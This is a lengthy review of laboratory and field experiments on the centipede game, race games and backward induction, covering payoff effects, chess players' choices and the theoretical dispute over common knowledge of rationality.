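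Players who meet the same population for 60 games learn a lot about it, and an experimenter can control what there is to learn. Murphy, Rapoport and Parco (2004), in *Population Learning of Cooperative Behavior in a Three-Person Centipede Game*, mixed people with computer players in populations of 21, regrouped them at random each round, and varied how cooperative the computer players were. The backward induction solution is the same for every such population, so if people's play drifts towards that of the computer players, they are learning about the other players in their population.

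### Two twelve-node games with opposite results

In a two-player experiment in Jena, play moved steadily towards the equilibrium even though the pot grew with every pass. Crosetto and Mantovani (2012), in *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, had 210 people play a twelve-node game 12 times in June 2012. Nobody met the same opponent twice, and the matching schedule kept players' choices from indirectly influencing their later opponents. When the screen showed the usual tree diagram, the average end node fell from 4.54 in the first game to 2.27 in the last. The drop of about 0.2 of a node per game was three times the pace in McKelvey and Palfrey's four-node game.

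Nagel and Tang's game in Bonn also had twelve nodes, yet play there stayed late for a hundred rounds. The main difference in payoffs is how the pot grew. In Bonn it grew by about 40% with each pass. In Jena it grew by a fixed €5, of which the taker got four fifths, so each pass added proportionally less than the one before. Taking paid €4 at node 1, €8 at node 2 and €48 at node 12, while the other player got a quarter as much. This makes passing a good bet early on and a poor one later:

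| Node | Taking pays | Passing pays if the opponent takes | Passing, then taking next turn, pays | Chance of a pass needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4 | €2 | €12 | 20% |
| 2 | €8 | €3 | €16 | 38% |
| 3 | €12 | €4 | €20 | 50% |
| 5 | €20 | €6 | €28 | 64% |
| 9 | €36 | €10 | €44 | 76% |

In Bonn, most games ended between nodes 6 and 10, and passing was worthwhile at most nodes if the opponent had about a 40% chance of passing next. In Jena, passing at nodes 6 to 10 was worthwhile only if that chance was at least two-thirds, so players who got that far and saw a few opponents take would soon have reason to stop earlier. This incentive is weaker near the start, because a first mover at node 1 should pass even if only one in four second movers will pass. The average ending node was still falling in the twelfth game, but these payoffs give some reason to expect the decline to slow before the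 average reaches node 1.

The payoffs may not fully explain the result, because the Bonn students also chose their moves in advance and played the same six opponents repeatedly.

Crosetto and Mantovani suggest that their players came closer to the equilibrium than most because even the first nodes offered large payoffs. The payment rule weakens this explanation, because each player was paid for only one game in 12, drawn at random. Taking at node 1 was therefore worth an average of 33 cents per game, less than the 40 cents McKelvey and Palfrey's first movers received each time they did so.

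Boredom is less likely to explain the decline here than in the 1992 experiment. Pairs who finished a game had to wait for everyone else in the room, so taking early saved a player some clicks but usually little time.

### What players can see

The Jena experiment mainly varied how the payoffs were presented. One group saw a tree with the final amounts at every node. A second group got only a formula, in which the player who takes earns four times the node's number and the other player earns the node's number. The third group saw what each pass would add to or subtract from the players' current earnings. All three groups played the same game and could work out the same amounts.

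| Display | Average ending, game 1 | Game 6 | Game 12 | Mistakes on the control questions | Time to answer them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with final payoffs | 4.54 | 3.67 | 2.27 | 0.51 | 104 seconds |
| Formula | 5.36 | 4.22 | 2.69 | 0.55 | 148 seconds |
| Gain or loss from each pass | 5.43 | 4.41 | 3.31 | 0.95 | 257 seconds |

Over all 12 games, the formula group stopped about half a node later than the tree group. Its stopping point moved earlier at about the same pace, but lagged by roughly two or three games. Crosetto and Mantovani infer that hiding the later payoffs makes it harder to reason backward. If so, a clear display brings players closer to the equilibrium from the start but doesn't make them learn faster.

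The third group casts some doubt on that inference. Its players found the game much harder to understand than the formula group did, and its display also drew attention to how each pass helps the other player. Both differences should have made games end later. Yet the two groups' overall averages were nearly the same, 4.17 and 4.08, and they differed clearly only in the last game. The difference between the tree and the formula wasn't statistically significant in the first game, before players had begun to influence one another. With only eight sessions for three displays, part of the later gap could come from which groups happened to get which display.

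Hiding the later payoffs kept players away from node 1 in Jena, but in an earlier experiment, *Clocks and Trees* (Cox and James 2012), it brought players there sooner. Some players saw the full tree, while others watched a clock that showed only the payoffs at the current node. The clock came from the Dutch auction, in which the price drops until someone buys. According to Cox and Sadiraj, play with the clock unravelled completely within a couple of games, whether people moved in turn or at the same time. It unravelled more slowly when they moved at the same time and could see the tree.

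Crosetto and Mantovani think the underlying games explain the difference. In Cox and James's game, players didn't know each other's payoffs, whoever failed to take got nothing, and waiting increased the prize relatively little. The game was hard to work out even with a tree. When it became harder still, players may have given up looking ahead and taken the prize available. The Jena game was easier and more generous, so players with less information still looked ahead, only not as far. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. The clock version also changed the wording so that players "acquired" something at a price, which may have made them think like bidders.

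The later replication supports part of this explanation, since the clock made little difference when both players knew all the payoffs. Across the three experiments, making the payoffs less visible led players to take earlier, take later, or play about the same. If the display simply helped or hindered backward reasoning, its effect should have been more consistent.

Information about other people has a similarly unstable effect. Maniadis told players how the whole group had behaved, and whether this moved them towards the equilibrium or away from it depended on the payoffs. That makes sense if players use the information to estimate the chance that the other player will pass. In the last round of the four-node game, second movers who reached node 2 passed 46% of the time. A first mover who learned this should pass, because she needs only a 14% chance that the second mover will pass. In Healy's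 winner-takes-nearly-all game, she would need at least a 78% chance, so the same information should lead her to take. Players would have less use for such figures if they had worked out what strangers would do by reasoning back from the last node.

### Better reasoning, or a smaller reward for passing?

In most of these experiments, play moved towards node 1 when passing became a worse bet. Fixing the total payoff, giving the non-taker nothing, or making the pot grow ever more slowly means that a player must be more confident that the opponent will pass before passing is worthwhile. With the original payoffs, taking at node 1 was usually a mistake against the other participants, but changing the payoffs can make it the right choice for a player who thinks one turn ahead and has seen a few opponents take.

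Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) reviewed centipede experiments and reached a different conclusion. They found frequent cooperation except under certain extreme conditions. The joint gain from cooperating, the risk of a cooperative move, the number of players and repetition were among the strongest influences, but Krockow and her colleagues consider concern for others the most powerful explanation for passing. The effect of the joint gain fits that view, and so does Healy's evidence of generosity when it costs little. But concern for others can't explain why students passed in the constant-sum games, and a purely selfish player would also respond to risk.

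The case for better reasoning is strongest in the large-stakes game. The odds were the same as with small stakes, but the players behaved very differently, perhaps because more money made them think harder. However, caution about large sums would also lead them to take rather than pass, and nobody gave them a different game afterwards to test whether they had learned anything general.

Play converged fastest in Cox and James's clock games, even though players there could see the least of what lay ahead. Backward induction requires a player to think about the end of the game, but a player who ignores everything after the current node will also take at the first node. The players in the clock games, who reached the equilibrium within a couple of games, may therefore have done so without looking ahead at all.

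In experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that the game's payoffs and length strongly affect how much people cooperate at first. Initial cooperation depended on how pessimistic a player had to be about others before defecting throughout became the better plan, which is much like the threshold for passing in the centipede game. Under every set of payoffs, cooperation broke down with experience in the way backward induction predicts. Players came to follow a simple rule of cooperating with a partner who cooperates, up to a certain round, and then defecting. Someone using that rule can learn to defect a round earlier because others have begun to, and repeat the adjustment many times, without ever working out that backward induction implies defecting from the first round.

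## Can people learn backward reasoning at all?

A player who understands backward induction may still pass in the centipede game, because she expects her opponent to pass or wants him to have more money. A race game removes both reasons. Two players take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches the target wins the whole prize. From most totals, the player to move can win whatever her opponent does, so she doesn't need to predict him. She also can't make the prize bigger by holding back. If she wants to win but misses the winning move, she hasn't worked out what that move is.

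### Working back from 15

In *Experience and insight in the race game* (2010), Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov used a board with positions numbered up to 15. A marker starts at position 1. The players take turns moving it forward one, two or three positions, and whoever moves it to 15 wins.

A player who moves from 12, 13 or 14 can reach 15 at once. From 11 she can only get to 12, 13 or 14, and her opponent then wins. Whoever moves the marker to 11 can therefore guarantee a win, so the game is a race to 11. By the same argument it is a race to 7, and before that a race to 3. The first mover can win every time by moving to 3, 7, 11 and 15.

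Mastering a race game takes slightly less than full backward induction. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) point out in *Checkmate* that a player only has to work back through her own moves and needn't solve for the opponent's best choice. In the centipede game she has to do both, so someone who masters a race game could still find the centipede game hard.

### Twenty games of practice

Gneezy and his co-authors had 72 people play this game 20 times. Players earned $5 for winning more than five games and $20 for winning more than eleven. *Experience and Abstract Reasoning in Learning Backward Induction* (Hawes, Vostroknutov and Rustichini, 2012) reports that players missed 38% of their chances to make a winning move in the first game, and hardly any by the end.

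Even the first-game figure shows some reasoning. Two players who always took an immediate win but otherwise moved at random would miss about 54% of their chances. If they also knew to move to 11, they would miss about 39%. So on average, people started out reasoning roughly one step back from the end, though some probably reasoned further and others not at all.

Nobody missed the final move to 15. Players missed the move to 11 less often than the move to 7, and the move to 7 less often than the move to 3. They also stopped making errors near the end of the game before they stopped making earlier ones. Thinking times peaked in the same order. Players who had to move from 11 thought longest in the first game, those at 7 in the fourth, and those at 3 in the fifth. None of these positions has a good move, so the extra thought could help them mainly in later games.

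This is the best evidence so far that people can learn to reason backward through practice. But the players learned in small steps, each building on the one before. A player who had suddenly grasped the general method should have stopped making all the errors at about the same time.

Losing may prompt players to start reasoning backward. In a summary of the race-game experiments, Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach note in *Exploring the capability to reason backwards* that Gneezy's players seemed to adopt the backward method only after a defeat. One explanation is that a loss makes a player look for the point where the game was lost, which is usually near the end. However, the losing player also sees someone else reach the winning numbers, and it is hard to separate the effect of the loss itself from what the player learns by watching.

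Hawes and colleagues looked for a brain response to losing by scanning 12 people as they played against a computer. When players had to move from 11, activity fell in the striatum, a region that responds to unexpected wins and losses. This response appeared early and then faded in the faster learners, but appeared only later in the slower ones. That pattern fits the idea that losses drive learning, but the difference between the two groups over time was not statistically significant (p = 0.158). Because the analysis compared a position where the player was about to lose with one where she could still win, the response may show only that players knew they were losing.

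Gneezy and his co-authors then gave 52 of their players a different race, with a target of 17 and moves of up to four positions, which makes the winning numbers 2, 7, 12 and 17. Players made significantly fewer mistakes than in the first race, though the second is theoretically harder. Part of the gain could be luck, since 7 is a winning number in both games and a player who had only memorised it would sometimes be right. Most players still needed a short period of learning, whereas someone who had learned the method itself could have worked out the new numbers before the first move. Only 20 of the 52 players (38%) made no mistakes, although Hawes and colleagues give this figure as 20 out of 72.

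### Starting with a shorter game

Starting with a game short enough to solve can also help people see the method. In *Epiphany in the Game of 21* (2010), Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler used a race in which players take turns adding one or two to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The second mover can always win by reaching every multiple of three. According to Levitt and colleagues, 14% of players solved it on their first move in the first round.

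Dufwenberg and his co-authors distinguish two insights. A player must first realise that the game has a solution she can calculate, and then she must calculate it. Someone who treats the game as a matter of luck or feel won't try to calculate the solution, however good she is at arithmetic. Playing a race to 6 beforehand made both insights more likely in the race to 21. But according to Brosig-Koch and colleagues' description of the results, even with this help people seemed to work out the solution in steps.

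Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016), in *King of the Hill*, tried the same approach in a game closer to the centipede game, because players have to predict what others will do. Players stand in a line and each gets one turn. A player can either stay idle, which ends the game, or charge the hill and replace the previous king. The final king gets $8, a replaced king gets nothing, and everyone else gets $4.

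With two players, the second should charge if he gets the chance, so the first should stay idle. With three, the last player would charge, so the second should stay idle, which makes it safe for the first to charge. A player only needs to think the next person is more likely than not to choose correctly. Nobody moves twice, so players never have to predict someone's later moves from an earlier mistake. This removes one of the theorists' main objections to backward induction in the centipede game.

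| Players in the line | Chose the complete backward solution, no earlier game | After playing the two-player game |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 33 of 38 (87%) | |
| Three | 5 of 21 (24%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Four | 4 of 21 (19%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |

Almost everyone solved the shortest game, but only 24% solved the game with one more player, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choices. Playing one round of the short game first roughly doubled the success rate in the longer games. The groups are small, however, and only the three-player improvement is significant at the 5% level, in a one-sided test. The most common mistake was to stay idle at every turn but the last, a cautious strategy that guarantees nobody can remove the player.

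Brosig-Koch and colleagues found much slower progress in six race games of different lengths. Children, teenagers and university students played each game twice against a computer. The player always moved first and could always win, but the computer took advantage of any mistake. On average, people won 1.9 of the six games the first time and 2.3 the second time. Only 13 of the 146 participants won the last game, a race to 21 with moves of up to four.

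The screen hid each game's length until the player clicked to reveal it, and players needed to know the length to reason backward from the end. In the first six games, 62% of players always uncovered the length before moving, and in the second six, 82% did. Nearly all of that improvement came from the first game, which many had started without looking. People therefore learned almost immediately that the end mattered, but took much longer to learn what to do about it.

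Large prizes don't remove the difficulty of reasoning backward. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) studied more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, where contestants play a game they could solve by reasoning backward from the end.

### Teaching the method

In these experiments, people had to discover backward induction themselves. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) taught it to some of their players and recorded what people looked at before they chose.

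Two players bargained over $5. The first player made an offer. If the second player rejected it, the pot halved to $2.50 and he made an offer. If she rejected that, the pot halved again to $1.25 and she made the last offer. She could keep practically all of the $1.25 in the third round, so he would have to offer her about $1.25 in the second, leaving about $1.25 for himself. She therefore needed to offer him only about $1.25 in the first round.

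| Who made the offer, and to whom | Average first offer |
|---|---|
| Untaught player to another person | $2.11 |
| Untaught player to a computer that plays the backward solution | $1.84 |
| Player taught backward induction, to the same kind of computer | $1.22 |

People who play against a computer have no reason to be generous or to worry that a small offer will be rejected out of pride. Replacing the human opponent with a computer closed about a third of the gap between the average offer and the backward solution, and teaching closed the rest. So most people in this experiment offered too much because they hadn't worked out the game, and they could learn to do so from a short explanation.

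The way players looked up the amounts supports this. The computer hid the size of the pot in each round until the player chose to look, and recorded the order and length of each look. A player who reasons backward needs to start with the third and last round. According to the working-paper version of *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, players didn't look at the amounts in that order, or for long enough, unless they had been taught to reason backward. These records are much more direct evidence about reasoning than the round in which someone stops a centipede game. Still, the taught players may only have followed a set of steps for this particular game.

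People can also choose correctly without reasoning backward. *Logic in the Lab* describes experiments at the University of Groningen with two-player games in which players had to work out what their opponent would expect them to do next.

*Logic in the Lab* (2013) reports that players made the best choice in more than 90% of games when they had step-by-step training, a clearer display and prompts to think about the opponent. But *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind* (Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues, 2012) found that most players of such a game started from the first decision, not the last, and reasoned forward for as long as they could. The study tested this by tracking where players looked.

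Johnson and colleagues also paired taught players with untaught ones to bargain. Offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the backward solution and $2.11. The taught players could find the solution, but they could no longer rely on it to predict what their opponents would accept.

In *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, Grehl and Tutić (2015) found that beliefs about other players' rationality did not explain how poorly people reasoned in a different kind of game. They gave 269 people a puzzle in which each player sees everyone's label but their own and must deduce their own from what the others announce. Participants played both with other people and with computer players they knew always reasoned correctly. Those who did better at race games also did better at this puzzle, which suggests a fairly general skill that many people lack.

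### Do chess players take at once?

Chess players practise thinking ahead for years, so they should find the backward solution if anyone does. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play a six-node centipede game at tournaments in Spain. 69% of first movers took at node 1, including all 26 grandmasters. Levitt and colleagues then ran the same game at two American tournaments and found almost the opposite.

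| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede games | 211 | 102 |
| First movers who took at node 1 | 69% | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters who took at node 1 | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| What players knew about the opponent | Another chess player | Not told, but probably guessed it was a chess player |
| Games with the same opponent | One | One centipede game and two race games |

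The payoffs were ten times those of McKelvey and Palfrey's six-node game, so taking at node 1 paid $4 and the one-in-seven threshold for passing still applied.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij's explanation is that expert chess players reason backward by habit and know that other experts do too. Their laboratory experiment, in which each person played ten games, supports the claim about knowing the opponent. When students played each other, only 3% of games ended at node 1. The rate was about ten times as high when students played chess players, and chess players ended the game at node 1 less often against students than against one another. Chess players who played one another converged on the equilibrium over the ten games.

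Students who played against chess players must have changed their forecasts of what their opponents would do, since facing a chess player doesn't make a student better at reasoning. A student who expects a chess player to take at node 2 has reason enough to take at node 1.

The grandmasters' choices are harder to explain this way. Of their 26 opponents, 22 had no chess title, according to the tournament data reproduced in Causal Methods' teaching page *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020). Taking made sense for a selfish grandmaster only if he or she was at least 86% sure that such an opponent would take at node 2. Among first movers with the next two titles, International Master and Federation Master, 11 passed at node 1. Three of their opponents also passed, and the first mover then took $16. Those 11 players earned an average of $5.82 by passing, compared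 with $4 for taking. Eleven games are too few to show whether the grandmasters gave up money by taking.

In the American sample, taking at node 1 was clearly less profitable than passing, which earned first movers $44.85 on average. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, since they often agree to a draw or arrange in advance to split the prize money. One grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy, but "this man is my friend. I can trust him." This habit of cooperating could explain why the Americans passed, but Spanish tournaments presumably have draws and prize-sharing too, so it doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

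The extra games with the same opponent don't explain the gap either. Players didn't know at the start that more games would follow, and among the 52 pairs who played the centipede game first, only one first mover took at node 1. The information about opponents may have mattered, because players who have to guess who they are facing can't be sure that the other person is guessing the same. But that seems a small difference to turn 26 out of 26 into 0 out of 16. The gap is far too large to be chance, and neither study explains both results.

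A chess title is not a measure of backward reasoning in general. In *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares*, over 6,000 chess players played a guessing game that rewards thinking about how others think. Grandmasters played much like everyone else, even against opponents of their own strength.

### Good reasoners who still pass

Levitt and colleagues measured backward reasoning directly by having each of their players also play two races to 100. In one, players could add any number from 1 to 9, so the winning totals were 10, 20, 30 and so on. In the other, they could add any number from 1 to 10, so the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89 and 100.

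In the first version, 57% of pairs had a player who reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. In the second, 13% had a player who did the same from the first winning total. Both versions require the same reasoning, but round numbers are easier to notice, so some of the success in the first version may have come from spotting a pattern. Players did better at the harder version if they had already played the easier one. In 15 of their 51 games, one player had solved it by a total of 12, compared with 7 of 51 games when the harder version came first. Levitt and colleagues report this difference as significant at the 1% level, though simply comparing the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.05.

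The researchers then sorted the players by how well they had done in the races and looked at how each group played the centipede game.

| Performance in the races | Players | Took at node 1 | Took at any node, as a share of all their turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in either race | 15 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Solved one at the first chance, or both before the last step | 66 | 0 of 17 | 37 of 130 (28%) |
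| Solved one before the last step | 36 | 2 of 20 | 25 of 78 (32%) |
| Solved neither before the last step | 87 | 2 of 55 | 28 of 184 (15%) |

The best and worst reasoners took about equally often. The whole sample has only four takes at node 1, so the data can't rule out a weak link between skill and taking there. But they do rule out that people who can reason backward usually take at once. None of the 27 first movers in the top two groups took at node 1. If even one in ten such people normally did, there would be no takes among 27 of them only about 6% of the time.

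The ten first movers with perfect records are especially informative because they had to open the harder race with a 1 and then make no mistakes, whereas a second mover could earn a perfect record partly because his opponent gave him few chances. These ten could reason back through ten of their own moves, more than the centipede game requires, and all of them passed when they played that game.

Two second movers with perfect records reached node 6, where the choice requires no backward reasoning, and still passed. Each gave up $64 to give the other player an extra $224. At least some players, then, could reason backward but didn't want the outcome it leads to. Others may have wanted only money and judged, correctly in this group, that passing would earn more.

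Levitt and colleagues also found that playing the centipede game first made people worse at the harder race. Only 6% of pairs then solved it on the first move, compared with 20% when the races came first. The players may have been tired, or the centipede game may have made them think about cooperation instead of treating the race as something to solve. Playing the races first had little effect on the centipede game. Of the 50 pairs who had just played one or both races, three had a first mover who ended the game at node 1.

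## What do the results imply for the assumption that players are rational?

A player who can reason backward but still passes at node 1, as many of the chess players did, hasn't necessarily acted irrationally. The prediction that players take at once follows from assumptions about what they want, how well they calculate and what they believe about each other. A pass shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one.

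### What immediate taking assumes

According to El-Gamal and colleagues, the first mover should take at once if it is common knowledge that both players are selfish and maximise expected utility. Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The four-node game actually needs less than that:

| Node | A player who wants only money takes if |
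|---|---|
| 4 | he sees that $3.20 is more than $1.60 |
| 3 | she is more than 86% sure that he would take at node 4 |
| 2 | he is more than 86% sure that she would take at node 3 |
| 1 | she is more than 86% sure that he would take at node 2 |

Each line depends on the one above it. The second mover can predict a take at node 3 only if he thinks the first mover wants money and expects him to take at node 4. So at node 1, the first mover needs a belief about his belief about her belief about him. If she has enough doubt about any of this, she should pass, even if both players are in fact selfish and never make mistakes.

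The experimenter also sets the dollar amounts but doesn't control what the players want. As Healy recounts, the economist Weibull pointed out in 2004 that nobody can test game theory without knowing this. The dollar amounts are only what Healy calls a game form. A player generous enough to pass whatever the opponent does isn't really playing a centipede game. Neither is a selfish player who might meet such a person, since she doesn't know what her opponent wants.

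Measuring players' preferences still doesn't let an experiment test rationality alone. Healy's test assumes that players weigh outcomes by their probabilities and that they care about the payments, not the act of passing itself. To measure how much a player values passing, an experimenter would sometimes have to make that player pass as part of the payment. An opponent who knew this would expect more passing, so the measurement would change the game.

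### What passing earned against real opponents

McKelvey and Palfrey's erratum gives the take rates over all 281 four-node games. We can use these rates to calculate what each choice earned on average against the opponents the students faced. For nodes 1 and 2, the last column assumes that a player who passes takes at their next turn.

| Node | Taking paid | Opponent passed next | Passing earned on average |
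|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | 161 of 261 (62%) | $1.06 |
| 2 | $0.80 | 57 of 161 (35%) | $1.39 |
| 3 | $1.60 | 14 of 57 (25%) | $2.18 |

At node 1, for example, passing earned an average of 0.383 × $0.20 + 0.617 × $1.60 = $1.06. A first mover who passed at both her nodes averaged $1.42, so the plan furthest from the backward induction solution was the most profitable one for first movers. Even a second mover who never took averaged $0.82 from node 2 onward, slightly more than he would have earned by taking there.

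The result for node 1 is secure, because second movers passed 62% of the time and passing would have stayed profitable at any rate above 14%. The result for node 3 is uncertain because it depends on 14 passes at node 4. If there had been only eight, taking would have earned more, and a few unusual students could account for the six extra passes.

Passing became less attractive in later games, and by the last round its advantage over taking at node 2 had fallen to seven cents. If one more first mover had taken at node 3 in that round, taking at node 2 would have been better by 17 cents. A second mover who passed in his early games and took in his late ones may therefore have chosen well throughout, without becoming more rational.

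These calculations assume that players care only about their average winnings. A cautious player needs better odds to justify passing. Suppose she values money by its logarithm, so that she is indifferent between a sure dollar and a coin flip for fifty cents or two dollars. She should then pass only if the chance that her opponent will pass in reply is more than one-third, compared with one-seventh for a player who isn't cautious. Against the pooled opponents, she should still pass at node 1 and, by a very small margin, at node 2, but should take at node 3.

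Only an extremely cautious player would be justified in taking at node 1. Someone who values a sum *x* at −1/*x* would prefer a sure dollar to a coin flip between fifty cents and a million dollars, but should still pass at node 1 if the second mover is more than 57% likely to pass. Second movers passed 62% of the time over the whole session. The last round, when the rate was 46%, was the only one in which such a player would have done better to take. Students also played nine or ten games, so one bad result mattered less to their total earnings than it would have in a single game.

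### How much did players lose?

In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (1997) measure how much more players could have earned by choosing differently. Across three experiments with stakes between $2 and $30, they estimate an average loss of between $0.03 and $0.64 per player. They also point out that people learn from the play they see, so a choice that loses money against the actual mix of opponents may still be the best one given what the player could observe.

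In the four-node game, first movers earned $1.13 per game on average, 29 cents less than they would have earned by always passing. Second movers earned $1.01, also 29 cents less than they would have earned with their best plan, which was to pass at node 2 and take at node 4. A first mover who followed the backward solution would have earned $1.02 less per game than one who always passed.

Much of the students' loss came from taking too soon, which could have seemed sensible to a student who was pessimistic about strangers. Passing at node 4 was the only losing choice that no belief about the other player could justify. Second movers did this 14 times and lost $1.60 each time, which averages 8 cents per game over all 281 games.

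Small losses are weak evidence of rationality, however, because very different patterns of play can produce them. Fudenberg and Levine found that small losses narrowed down the outcome in only one of their three experiments. In the four-node game, suppose second movers always pass at node 2 and pass at node 4 slightly more than one time in seven. They lose about 23 cents per game, and first movers are right to pass at both their nodes, so every game reaches node 4. But every game can also end at node 1 without anyone losing anything. We can therefore predict almost nothing about where the game will end by assuming that players lose less than 25 cents per game.

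### The choice that does count against selfish maximisation

At the first three nodes, a selfish player can justify either move, depending on what they believe the opponent will do. At node 4 the opponent has no moves left, so no such belief can justify passing, and Westveld and Hoff were surprised that anyone passed there. Students passed 14 times at node 4, which is 25% of the choices made there but less than 2% of the 760 choices they made in these sessions. In the six-node game, 4 of the 26 second movers who reached the last node passed, each giving up $6.40.

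Only second movers who had passed at node 2 could reach node 4, so the 25% probably overstates how common this behaviour was. If everyone who took at node 2 would also have taken at node 4, second movers were willing to pass at both nodes in about 15% of games.

These passes show that some players were unselfish or bad at maximising, or both, but they don't show which. In Healy's low-risk game, passing at the last node cost the second mover $1 and gave the first mover $6 more, and 31% of the second movers who reached that node passed. Healy also asked all 27 second movers how they valued the two endings. Three preferred the one they would reach by passing, and four were indifferent. So about a quarter had no reason to take, which could account for most of the passing.

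Another of Healy's results points towards generosity. In simple games where both players moved at once, many people made choices that didn't fit their own stated values and forecasts. This happened much less when one player could see the other's move before choosing, and a second mover at node 4 is in a similar position. But generosity was more expensive in McKelvey and Palfrey's game, where giving the other player $5.60 cost $1.60, so mistakes may explain a larger share of the passes there.

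People who chose inconsistently in one of Healy's games were no more likely than other players to do so in another. That makes it hard to sort players into rational and irrational types, as some models of the centipede game do.

### What should a player believe after an unexpected pass?

Theorists disagree about whether rationality would require players to take at once, even if every player were selfish and never made a mistake. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proves that it would if the players had common knowledge of each other's rationality. The proof covers any game in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. It assumes that players would choose rationally even at nodes they know play will never reach.

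Critics objected to that last assumption. The backward argument that the first mover should take at node 1 depends on a prediction of how the second mover would respond if she passed. But if the players' rationality is common knowledge, she can't pass. If she did, he would have to give up that assumption, so the argument can no longer use it to predict his response. Binmore concludes that rational players wouldn't necessarily go back to their backward-induction plans after such a move. Levitt and colleagues summarise a further conclusion by Reny that, because players can't keep believing everyone is rational after a pass at node 1, later play needn't follow the backward solution, and passing at node 1 can itself be rational.

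Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, rejects the criticism but shows how to avoid it in this game. The new proof assumes only that players choose rationally at nodes that play reaches. Suppose this is common knowledge at the start, and that node 3 is the last node play could reach. At node 2 the second mover then knows that the first mover will take at node 3 and leave him forty cents. He should take eighty cents instead, so play could not have reached node 3. The same reasoning rules out every node after the first, and it doesn't depend on what anyone would do after an impossible move.

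Knowledge in this proof means absolute certainty, which rules out being wrong. Aumann notes that the result doesn't hold if players merely give probability 1 to each other's rationality, and a player with that belief can still be wrong and may have to think again.

Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, studies players of the second kind. Everyone begins by giving probability 1 to everyone's rationality, to everyone's being equally sure of it, and so on. The first mover then passes at node 1. Ben-Porath describes three ways in which the second mover might explain this:

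| His explanation | What he expects at node 3 in the four-node game | His best move at node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She is irrational and flips a coin at every node | An even chance that she passes | Pass, worth $1.80 on average |
| She is rational but thinks that he flips coins | She passes, hoping for $6.40 | Pass, worth $3.20 |
| She is rational, and passed because she expected him to think she flips coins | She takes | Take, worth $0.80 |

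In each explanation, someone believes that one of the players is irrational. Ben-Porath credits Reny with showing that this is unavoidable, because the players can't still be certain of each other's rationality once the first mover has passed. Rationality alone doesn't determine which explanation the second mover should choose. If the first mover thinks he will choose one of the first two, she is right to pass.

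Ben-Porath proves exactly which endings this allows. Under the theorem, the four-node game can end at node 1, 2 or 3, but not later. A rational first mover passes at node 1 only if she thinks the second mover may pass too. His pass therefore doesn't surprise her, and at node 3 she is still certain that he is rational and would take at node 4, so she takes at node 3.

If players also expect a small chance of accidental error at every node, the backward induction solution holds again. The second mover can then treat a pass at node 1 as a rational player's mistake and expect the first mover to take at her next turn. But the errors have to be rare, because more than one pass in seven at node 4 would make passing at node 3 worthwhile again.

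### What experiments can add to the dispute

These theorems are conditional on their assumptions, so no experiment can refute them. Players passed at node 1 in 261 of the 281 four-node games. If Aumann is right, the students in those 261 games did not have common knowledge that both players were rational and wanted only money, which is unsurprising among anonymous strangers. Levitt and colleagues quote Aumann's remark that most people would say "if this is rationality, they want none of it."

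Experiments can measure how far players trust each other's rationality. In a study by Kneeland that Healy describes, players sat in a ring. One had a move that was best whatever the others did, the next had to predict that move, the next had to predict the second player's move, and so on. Kneeland estimated that 93% of people were rational in this sense, but only 71% were also confident that others were. The share fell further with each added layer of belief, and the backward solution to the four-node game requires three such layers.

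Experiments can also measure what people believe after a pass. Wang found that second movers who had seen the first mover pass were rarely certain both that she was rational and that she thought they were rational. That fits Reny's point that players can't hold such beliefs after the pass. But many of Wang's second movers weren't certain of this even before the game began, so the pass often can't explain their lack of certainty.

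Anyone who had played a few games in McKelvey and Palfrey's sessions would not have been surprised by a pass at node 1, but the second mover still had to predict whether the first mover would pass again at node 3. Over the whole session, first movers who reached node 3 passed 35% of the time. None of Ben-Porath's three explanations accounts for that rate by itself, since they imply rates of 50%, 100% and 0%, so the students probably passed for a mixture of reasons. A second mover who treated every pass as a slip by a perfect reasoner would have expected no further passes and taken at node 2, earning 59 cents less on average than by passing.

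Where games ended is a poor test of Ben-Porath's weaker condition, which requires them to end at one of the first three nodes. Players who flipped a coin at every node to decide whether to stop would meet this requirement in seven games out of eight. The number of games that met it rose from 19 of 29 in the first round to 27 of 29 in the last, but that rise is weak evidence of a move towards mutual certainty of rationality.

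The data show that it is much safer to assume that one person is rational than to assume what everyone believes. Rampal's experts, for example, departed from the backward solution because they were maximising, not out of concern for others. The data can't settle what a perfectly rational player should conclude from a move he was certain would never happen, because that depends on what rationality means.

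The centipede game is also an unusually hard test of the stronger assumption. Levitt and colleagues quote McKelvey and Palfrey as deliberately choosing "an environment in which we expect Nash equilibrium to perform at its worst." The prediction's failure here is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails in other games. Engineering & Science does, however, compare the centipede game to a speculative bubble, like the one in property in the 1980s. If all investors were perfectly rational and foresaw the collapse, nobody would buy in and the bubble would never grow. In practice, the investors who sell just before everyone else do best. To do that, they need to forecast how long other people will hold on, and backward induction would make that forecast less accurate.
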